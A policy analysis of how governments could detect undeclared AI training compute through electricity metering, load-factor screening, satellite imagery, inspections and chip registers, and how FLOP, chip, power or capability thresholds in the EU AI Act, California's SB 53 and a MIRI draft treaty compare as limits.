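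The power entering any part of this chain must equal the power leaving it plus losses, so a utility can compare the readings to look for unmetered use. Engineers call this comparison an energy balance. Suppose a feeder supplies an average of 4,000 kW over an hour. Its customers' meters record 3,850 kW, and the utility expects the wires to lose 120 kW as heat. The remaining 30 kW is unaccounted for.

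Parshall tried it on the campus network at Caltech, where the balance normally varied by 3.6 to 5.3 kW. Switching on a 26 kW load would cause a change five to seven times as large. But about once a day, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 19 to 24 kW, and the largest of these were close to 26 kW. The campus meters took a reading every second, while a utility feeder can have more than a thousand customers whose meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour.

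An energy balance finds only electricity that nobody is billed for. If a company pays for the electricity it uses to train models, its meter records the load and the balance shows no gap. To find that company, an inspector has to look for an unusual pattern in customers' meter readings.

### Sixteen chips on one meter

The smallest cluster Parshall considers has 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow without registration. Each chip, including its share of the server, draws about 1 kW in use, and Parshall adds 60% for cooling. The cluster would therefore draw about 26 kW continuously, roughly as much as 20 average American households.

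Plenty of businesses use that much. Of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings, about 943,000 average more than 25 kW. The cluster is unusual because its demand is so steady, which engineers measure with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A shop that averages 30 kW and peaks at 60 kW has a load factor (average power divided by peak power) of 0.5, which is typical of a business that closes at night. A cluster that trains day and night has a load factor close to 1, because utility meters average out the swings within each training step. About 85% of U.S. commercial meters can already collect the data needed to calculate load factor.

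Parshall checked the records of 796 real buildings that drew at least 50 kW on average. Only six, or 0.8%, had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, the test would flag about 7,000 ordinary ones, few enough for inspectors to visit within a year.

The true number is probably higher, because most of those records come from universities and public buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that telephone exchanges, buildings with a lot of refrigeration and factories that never stop also have flat demand. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic than Parshall about small sites in general, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use around 100 kW, but they compare only the size of the load. Parshall's argument is stronger for a cluster with its own meter, because few of those customers use the same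 amount at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m.

### How many inspections?

The load factor is much less useful when a cluster shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that the meter data would expose any cluster using more than a fifth of the customer's electricity, and that inspectors would have to find smaller ones by visiting sites at random. About 235,000 U.S. sites are large enough to contain a 16-chip cluster below that share. The number of visits needed is:

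visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)]

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 131 clusters to finish in two years. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit about 2.3% of the possible sites, or roughly 2,650 a year.

| Size of hidden run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year | If half of visits to the right site fail | If inspectors don't know the cluster size |
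|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more clusters, so each random visit is more likely to reach one. Parshall compares the number of inspections needed with the roughly 30,000 made each year by OSHA, the U.S. workplace safety agency. Parshall concludes that the workload would be on the same order in many scenarios, though most of the estimates are far lower and only those for the smallest run approach or exceed 30,000. The Spanish utility Endesa made about 428,000 inspections for electricity fraud in 2024, although checking a meter is much quicker than searching a factory.

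The first estimate in each row is optimistic because it assumes that every visit to the right site succeeds and that the meter data reveal every cluster above the one-fifth share. When Parshall tested a very simple screen on 804 real meters, it missed 17% to 26% of the clusters it should have caught. Allowing for those misses roughly doubles the number of inspections. If half the visits to the right site also failed, the total would be about four times the first estimate. Finding a 10^26 FLOP run would then take around 10,600 inspections a year, which is still feasible, but finding a 10^25 FLOP run would take nearly 100,000.

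Better training software makes the search harder. Epoch AI's central guess is that training software becomes ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in two years, and the first estimate would rise from about 270 inspections a year to 24,100. Parshall's two-year deadline assumes a treaty that slows this progress to 50% a year, in which case the same rise would take about 11 years.

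Finding one of 131 clusters would remove less than 1% of the run's computing power, so the inspections would work mainly by deterring operators and giving investigators a lead. In Parshall's model, an operator cheats only if:

chance of getting caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 95% chance of detection deters an operator only if the gain from undeclared computing is less than 19 times the penalty. A company that expected billions of dollars from a leading model might accept that risk if the penalty were a modest fine.

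People could also reveal the run. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs about one hands-on repair a year, so a run with 131 clusters would need at least one or two full-time technicians. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice the equipment too.

### One large site

A single site that performed 10^27 FLOP in two years, at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, would need:

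10^27 FLOP ÷ (1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 740 days × 86,400 s/day) ≈ 20,000 H100s

An undeclared cluster of 20,000 chips would draw 32 MW at 1.6 kW per chip, including cooling, as much as 26,000 homes. That would be about a fifth of the power used at an industrial site averaging 150 MW. Parshall estimates that only about fifty U.S. industrial sites average that much or more, so inspectors could visit all of them every year.

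Satellites can also find sites of this size. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of the cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers usually used for much larger buildings. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single small test, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

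Satellite images give only a rough idea of a site's power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. It also finds that satellite images are better for following construction than for discovering unknown sites. Public searches also rely on news reports and permits. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss obscure sites, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing.

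Infrared images can help show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling never stop. But they doubt that ordinary satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, or always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends combining images with inspections of suspect sites.

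### What utilities have already found

Utilities already search for hidden loads of a similar size, mostly cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines. BC Hydro, British Columbia's public utility, was losing about 850 GWh a year to theft before it installed smart meters, according to its *Smart meter fact sheet*. Parshall estimates from police records that the lights at a typical cannabis farm stealing power drew 20 to 32 kW, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. Together, these figures imply 3,000 to 4,800 such farms. BC Hydro later reported that it had cut theft by more than 80%.

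These are the utility's own estimates, and an opposition politician accused it of inflating the original losses. *Letter from Greg Reimer* (Reimer, 2016) rejected the accusation on the utility's behalf and cited a university study that supported the estimated scale of the theft.

Energy balancing can explain only part of the fall in electricity theft. The utility's system for comparing readings from about 9,100 points on its grid came into use around 2015, but theft had been falling since 2012. Smart meters and simpler analysis came before that system. Energy balancing also couldn't find growers who paid for their electricity. BC Hydro's *Fact sheet* puts the share who stole it at more than 60%, so up to 40% may have been paying customers.

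The cryptocurrency mines in Chelan County, Washington, are a closer match for undeclared AI, because most of the miners paid their bills. In spring 2018, staff reviewing meter readings saw one apartment's use jump from about 500 kWh a month to more than 11,000, an average of 15 kW, according to the local station KPQ. When they visited, nobody lived there and the windows were open to the cold. By then the utility had found at least 28 unauthorised mines. Wright (2022), who used to run the utility, told Congress in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations* that some mines were discovered through unusual failures of local grid equipment or dramatic increases in bills.

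But Chelan's staff could rely on size because 15 kW is extraordinary for an apartment. A load of 26 kW is normal for a commercial building, so a search for AI clusters would have to rely on steady demand instead. Energy use per square foot might also help. Wright said that mines often used more than 500 kWh per square foot a year, compared with less than 50 for a typical grocery store.

The utilities also had their own reasons to look. Theft cost British Columbia's utility about $100 million a year, and the Chelan utility worried about fires and overloaded wires. A computing cluster that pays its bill and doesn't overload the wires is a good customer, so utilities would probably search for it only if a regulator required them to.

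### Privacy and false leads

Sacramento's public utility searched its customers' data for signs of cannabis growing and sent police more than 33,000 tips. By 2023 it was flagging homes that used 2,800 kWh a month, an average of 3.8 kW. Its analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain such use, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). A 16-chip cluster draws about seven times as much power, so a search for one would wrongly flag far fewer homes.

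In November 2025, a California court ruled that the programme broke a state law protecting customers' electricity data. The utility had repeatedly searched the records of all 650,000 customers without evidence of a particular crime, according to EFF, a digital rights group that represented the people who sued. The judge dismissed a separate claim under the state constitution.

A national search for undeclared computing would also examine customers who weren't already under suspicion, so it would probably need new legislation in places with laws like California's. Parshall notes that U.S. law protects businesses less than homes from searches and that officials can use administrative warrants. A search limited to commercial and industrial meters would be easier to defend, and it would miss little undeclared computing because a 26 kW load stands out so much in a home.

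### Off-grid power, false alarms and foreign grids

Parshall's study excludes sites that generate all their own power off the grid. This is a serious gap because many developers plan to build such sites, though large power plants are hard to hide. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, while the permits available to xAI covered only 15. A small generator would be much less visible.

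Nobody has tried Parshall's method on a national grid, or even on a full utility feeder. At national scale, false alarms could overwhelm inspectors. Parshall also tested a detector that uses meters further up the grid to look for the rhythm of training, which Kimpson and colleagues look for inside declared sites. It was set to raise about one false alarm a day on each line. At that rate, 200,000 feeders would produce about 6 million false alarms a month.

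The method also depends on honest data, so it suits a government searching its own country for private operators. If a foreign government ran the hidden site, it could control the meter readings and refuse inspections. Other countries could still search by satellite without that government's permission, but satellite detection becomes unreliable for sites below about 10 MW.

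## What would a limit have to measure to work?

A limit works if a data centre's operator can't obey it and still cause the problem the government wanted to prevent. This is fairly easy to arrange when the problem is strain on the grid, because the meter at a site's grid connection records the power draw that causes it. AI has no equivalent meter. To slow the training of leading models, a government would do best to limit the number of operations used to train each one, but if it wants to reduce everyday use of AI, there is no good single quantity to limit.

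| Purpose | Quantity to limit | Where to measure it | Who can check | Workaround that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid reliability | Megawatts drawn from the grid when supply is short | Grid connection | Grid operator | Moving the load to another grid that is also short |
| Household bills | The site's share of the cost of power lines and generating capacity | Grid connection and the utility's accounts | Utility regulator | On-site gas plants, which can raise fuel prices |
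| Emissions | Greenhouse gases from all the site's electricity, hour by hour | Every power source, including on-site plants | Environmental regulator | Moving to a place without the rule |
| Slowing frontier training | Total FLOP used to train each model | Chips and training records at every site involved | Inspectors with access to both | Better algorithms; training abroad |
| Limiting deployed AI | No single quantity; particular uses, or the capability of models on offer | Companies that run or use the models | Regulators, mainly at large companies | Models that people download and run themselves |

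### Bills and emissions

A rule about household bills depends more on accounting than on metering. Two data centres that each draw 20 MW can impose very different costs if one is beside an underused power line and the other needs a new substation. A regulator has to decide which costs each site caused, and companies will dispute the decision.

Emissions depend on when a site uses electricity as well as how much. Ireland's connection policy requires renewable projects to supply most of a data centre's consumption over a year, so a site could run on gas power through a calm week and make up the difference with wind power later. Comparing consumption with renewable supply every hour would show when the site relied on gas. Better software can help an operator meet an emissions limit, but this is compliance rather than a way around the limit, because it reduces emissions as the government intended.

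### Megawatts, chips, FLOP or capability?

A government trying to slow AI could limit any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Known before training starts? | Still accurate after better chips? | Still accurate after better algorithms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | Yes | No | No |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Yes | Mostly | No |
| FLOP per model | As an estimate | Yes | No |
| Tested capability | No | Yes | Yes |

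A limit in megawatts is the easiest to check but goes out of date fastest. Moving from H100s and 16-bit numbers to Rubins and 8-bit numbers gives the 20 MW example site about six times as much computation. Counting H100-equivalents accounts for the better hardware. Scher and Thiergart point out that a government can also track chips from the factory, because only a few companies make them. But a limit on chips restricts both training and inference, since a hospital's chatbot and a frontier training run can use the same GPUs.

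A limit on FLOP per model applies only to training. The FLOP total is the same whether the developer uses one site or eight, and whether the electricity comes from the grid or from a gas turbine next door. But no instrument measures it directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, sets out two ways to estimate it. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, as in the 20 MW example. The other uses the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. Both need information that the developer holds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical check on the figures that developers report.

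Capability is closest to what these governments worry about. But a developer can't test a model until it has trained it, and by then someone could steal or misuse it. Scher and Thiergart add that evaluators need to know they are testing the right model, and that the science of testing is still at an early stage.

As models improve, tests also become too easy to tell the leading ones apart, so a regulator would have to keep replacing the tests with harder ones. One study in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining the scores from several benchmarks into one measure of capability. Its examples include HumanEval, a set of short programming problems on which leading models already score close to 100%.

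FLOP is therefore the best limit to apply before training, with capability tests afterwards to show whether the limit is in the right place.

### The thresholds in law and on paper

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model because of its capabilities, even if its training used less compute.

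Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before those powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

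California's 2025 law SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman, it requires transparency and incident reporting, bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million. Neither law stops anyone from training a larger model.

A limit could work by measuring the computation used in training and the computing power of chip clusters, as a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared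 facility. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

The draft's limit is well below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. With H100s and 16-bit numbers, the 20 MW site would cross the draft's limit in a little over two days and the EU's threshold in 23 days. At the end of its 90-day run, it would still be well below California's threshold.

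The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes a different approach. Senator Bernie Sanders' office announced it on September 3, 2026 (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), before the sponsors had released the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). It has not become law.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence by what an AI can do and gives no figure for computation or power. The definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who tried to violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which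 presumably means forced dissolution. The Act would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

Better algorithms can't get around this definition, because it covers a dangerous model no matter how little computation the model needed. But it's hard to apply. On a literal reading, the first part may already cover today's leading models, which outperform most people on a wide range of written tasks. Nobody could safely run a full test of the second part. A developer planning a training run also couldn't know in advance whether the resulting model would be illegal.

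The MIRI draft defines superintelligence in similar terms, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build such a system, so an inspector has to establish only how many operations the developer used. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

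### Limiting the AI that people already use

Deployed AI is the hardest case in the table. A power cap limits how many answers a site can give, but Google's 33-fold efficiency gain in a year shows how quickly that number can rise. Counting answers directly wouldn't help much either, because a recipe and a plan for a cyberattack would each count as one.

Regulators also have to know where the models are. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside one data centre, then watching that data centre closely. This can't work for a model whose developer has already published the parameters. The MIRI draft accepts that people will go on using such models and tries only to prevent large modifications to them.

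Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work. They could set the second problem aside in August 2025 because the models of that time didn't seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They expected the problem to become harder to set aside as models improved. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

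A government concerned about jobs or fraud can restrict particular uses of AI instead. For example, a rule against letting AI dismiss employees applies to the employer, who is easy to find. It applies equally whether the model runs in a 20 MW data centre or on a laptop. However, restricting uses doesn't address a model that is dangerous because of its general abilities.

### What inspectors would need

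A FLOP limit needs supporting measures, because developers who want to exceed it have a reason to under-report. Ansari rates 20 such measures on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Those that need people and paperwork are mostly ready, but those that need new hardware are years away.

Physical inspection is ready to use now. The MIRI draft cites the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The draft also puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must switch off a group of chips if inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing.

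Whistleblower protection needs a law but no technology. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be effective because employees can reveal what no sensor would record, such as the purpose of a project. By the MIRI draft's estimate, the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so a large secret project would probably have to involve some of them.

Ansari rates a chip register as possible in the near term. The MIRI draft would give governments 120 days to list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the AI chips in every covered cluster, and would require an update every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had seen it destroyed, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap.

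The register needs a precise unit, because a Rubin counts as slightly more than 4 H100-equivalents at 16 bits but 8.8 at 8 bits. The draft's definition permits both figures, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents could allow either three Rubins or one. A law would have to specify which figure to use, and the 8-bit one seems better for AI because so much training now uses 8-bit numbers.

Speed alone is also a poor test, because a cluster's memory determines how large a model it can train. The A100 is about a third as fast as the H100, but one version has the same 80 GB of memory. A limit based only on speed would allow 50 of these A100s, which have 4,000 GB of memory in total. Rahman recommends limiting both speed and memory, and the MIRI draft now does. Its memory limit of 1,280 GB would allow only 16.

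A limit would also have to count chips at separate sites together when they share a workload. S. 4214 does this for connected sites under common control. The MIRI draft goes further and includes any chips that share a workload over a network, whoever owns them. That would cover a project like Covenant-72B, whose many participants had no common owner. However, proving that chips were sharing a workload would be harder than looking up who owns a building.

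Re-running declared work is less developed. The operator records what its chips did and saves copies of the model during training. A verifier repeats a sample of the steps and checks that the results match. If the operator can account for nearly all its chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), too few remain for a forbidden run. Rival governments would need to re-run the steps on a computer that both trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A domestic regulator could re-run them inside the operator's own building.

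The most convenient way to measure a chip's use would be to have the chip report it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that sends its computation totals directly to an international agency. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers those counters the weakest basis for enforcement because they were built for debugging and can be accessed through the chip's firmware. A stronger design would route the chip's data through a separate processor in a tamper-proof case.

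Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Adding the hardware to existing chips could be quicker. Scher and colleagues think this would take one or two years once the mechanism was ready. Their estimate assumes that governments already know where the chips are, which is a good reason to start with the register.

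### Revising the thresholds

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. So far, the pressure has mostly been to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 and a regular review. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although it could expect tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

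Raising the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP makes sense because it is meant to pick out the most advanced models for extra scrutiny, and it covers more and more ordinary models as developers train larger ones. But a government that wants to keep AI below a fixed level of capability has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve.

The table shows how far a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall. At 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, about 400 H100s can perform that many operations in a year. The last column shows how many H100s it would take to reach the reduced limit.

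| Algorithmic gain per year | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | H100s needed to reach the two-year limit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^24 | about 160 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 44 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 4 |

After two years at the fastest rate, inspectors would have to look for groups of four chips. Four chips would cost about $125,000 at the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, so a small business or a wealthy hobbyist could own them. Each reduction in the limit would cover more people who have no interest in frontier AI, and would make hardware that some companies recently bought much less useful.

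Governments would also need a fast way to change the limit. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to it. If models in the monitored band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, started to show worrying abilities, that would be evidence that the limit was too high.

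Scher and colleagues don't think lowering the FLOP limit can work indefinitely, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training algorithms and more efficient AI chips, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

### What energy rules can still contribute

Limiting electricity is a poor way to slow AI, but checking how much each site uses is still useful. Someone can smuggle chips across a border in a lorry, but a substation is too large to move that way. A government that tracks both chips and electricity is more likely to notice a site missing from one of its lists, because unregistered chips still draw power and a site with its own generators still has to buy chips.

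Energy rules also apply early, because a large data centre needs permits and a grid connection well before it trains anything. At that stage, a utility can ask what the site is for. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, already has a separate category for customers with at least 50 kW of equipment for mining cryptocurrency. A similar category for AI would give inspectors a list of sites to visit.

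Ansari considers coarse power monitoring deployable today, so it could be in place while engineers develop chips that report their own use.

These checks share some weaknesses. A foreign government that made its own chips and controlled its own grid could keep a site off both lists. And if training a dangerous model ever took only a few dozen chips, electricity use would give very little warning.

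### Does governing AI mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller argues that no clear line separates governing AI from governing the rest of the digital world. AI depends on data, computing power, networks and software, so a government would need control over all four to control AI in general. The Living Library's *It's just distributed computing* summarises the conclusion that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". Mueller would regulate specific applications instead.

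In *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 19 researchers argue instead that computing power differs from the other inputs and makes more targeted rules possible. Data and software are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects made in very few factories. Scher and colleagues note that current AI chips are also easy to tell apart from phone chips because they have large amounts of fast memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. Their limit of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would affect almost no private individuals.

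That partly answers the objection. A register of large clusters is far from total control, but it would include computers unrelated to AI, because the MIRI draft covers "every supercomputer".

The rest of the MIRI draft supports Mueller's case. Developers would have to show inspectors their training data. The technical body could restrict the speed of the links between chips, and anyone training a medium-sized model could use only approved techniques. Governments would interview AI researchers and monitor their employment. Together with the limit on chips, these provisions cover all four of Mueller's elements.

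So the objection is weak against a rule like the EU's, which requires a few large developers to report and test their models, but strong against a ceiling on capability that has to last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept most of the drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI and some risk of authoritarian abuse, because they think the alternative could be human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will find those drawbacks far too great.

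Mueller's group also doubts that governments would ever agree. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that verification isn't the main obstacle. When the group tried to set up a neutral body for attributing cyberattacks, the hard part was getting rival states to commit. It also argues that nobody could force a large and powerful country to stop, even if inspectors could detect every violation. Scher and Thiergart reply in part that good verification can make agreements possible, as it has in the past. Both sides may be right, because states won't sign an agreement they can't verify, but they also need other reasons to sign.

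A domestic law avoids this problem because a government can enforce it on its own companies, but the government then has to deal with competition from abroad.

### A 20 MW rule rewritten to slow training

Suppose Congress wanted to rewrite the 20 MW threshold in the U.S. Senate's moratorium bill solely to prevent American developers, for two years, from training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. That is about a tenth of the compute used in a typical recent frontier training run.

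The rule has to start from chips, because lowering the power threshold wouldn't be practical. With Nvidia's Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers, a site drawing only about 200 kW could perform 10^25 operations in a year. A threshold that low would also apply to many hospitals and large supermarkets.

Owners would register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, measured by speed or memory. Chips that shared a workload would count as one cluster. At least 13 unregistered clusters would have to work together for two years to reach the limit of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would concentrate on clusters of 200 or more H100-equivalents, since about 200 H100s could reach the limit on their own in that time.

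The limit would apply to the model and count all its training, at every site and in every number format, plus the training of any earlier model the developer started from. It would also apply to American companies abroad, because otherwise they could rent chips in another country. The penalty would have to be large. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is less than the $3.5 million that the 20 MW site would spend on electricity for one 90-day run. A fine set as a share of turnover, as in the EU, would be much harder to dismiss as a cost of doing business.

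To show that the 20 MW site had not done a run of 10^25 FLOP, its operator would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours. The site's 12,549 H100s provide about 220 million chip-hours in two years, and such a run needs as few as 1.4 million chip-hours, or 0.6%, if the chips run at their 8-bit peak. An electricity meter can't account for chip-hours that precisely, and nobody has shown that re-running samples of the work can either.

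Dividing the site would make this easier. The operator could declare 11,549 of its chips for inference only and accept slow links between small groups of them, which would make large-scale training inefficient. Inspectors would use a fast power meter to look for the rhythm of training in those chips' power draw. The other 1,000 chips, for research, could run for at most 17.5 million chip-hours in two years, and the operator would have to account for about 92% of those hours. That is still difficult, but inspectors could concentrate on a much smaller room.

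Electricity use would provide a check on the register. If inspectors had counted 12,549 H100s and the site drew 24 MW instead of the expected 20, the extra 4 MW could power about 2,500 more. The operator would have to show that the extra power was going to cooling or some other use.

Congress would also have to decide whether to lower the limit as algorithms improve. If the limit stayed at 10^25 FLOP for both years and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could end the period with models that would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, which is close to the current frontier. To prevent that, the law could cut the limit to a third after the first year and let an agency adjust the figure after testing the newest permitted models. Companies would at least know the schedule before they bought their chips.

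The rewritten rule would not limit electricity use. An operator could build a 500 MW site and use it entirely for inference, so the rule would not help neighbours worried about their electricity bills. They would need a separate limit on the power a site can draw from the grid, and 20 MW might be a sensible threshold for that.
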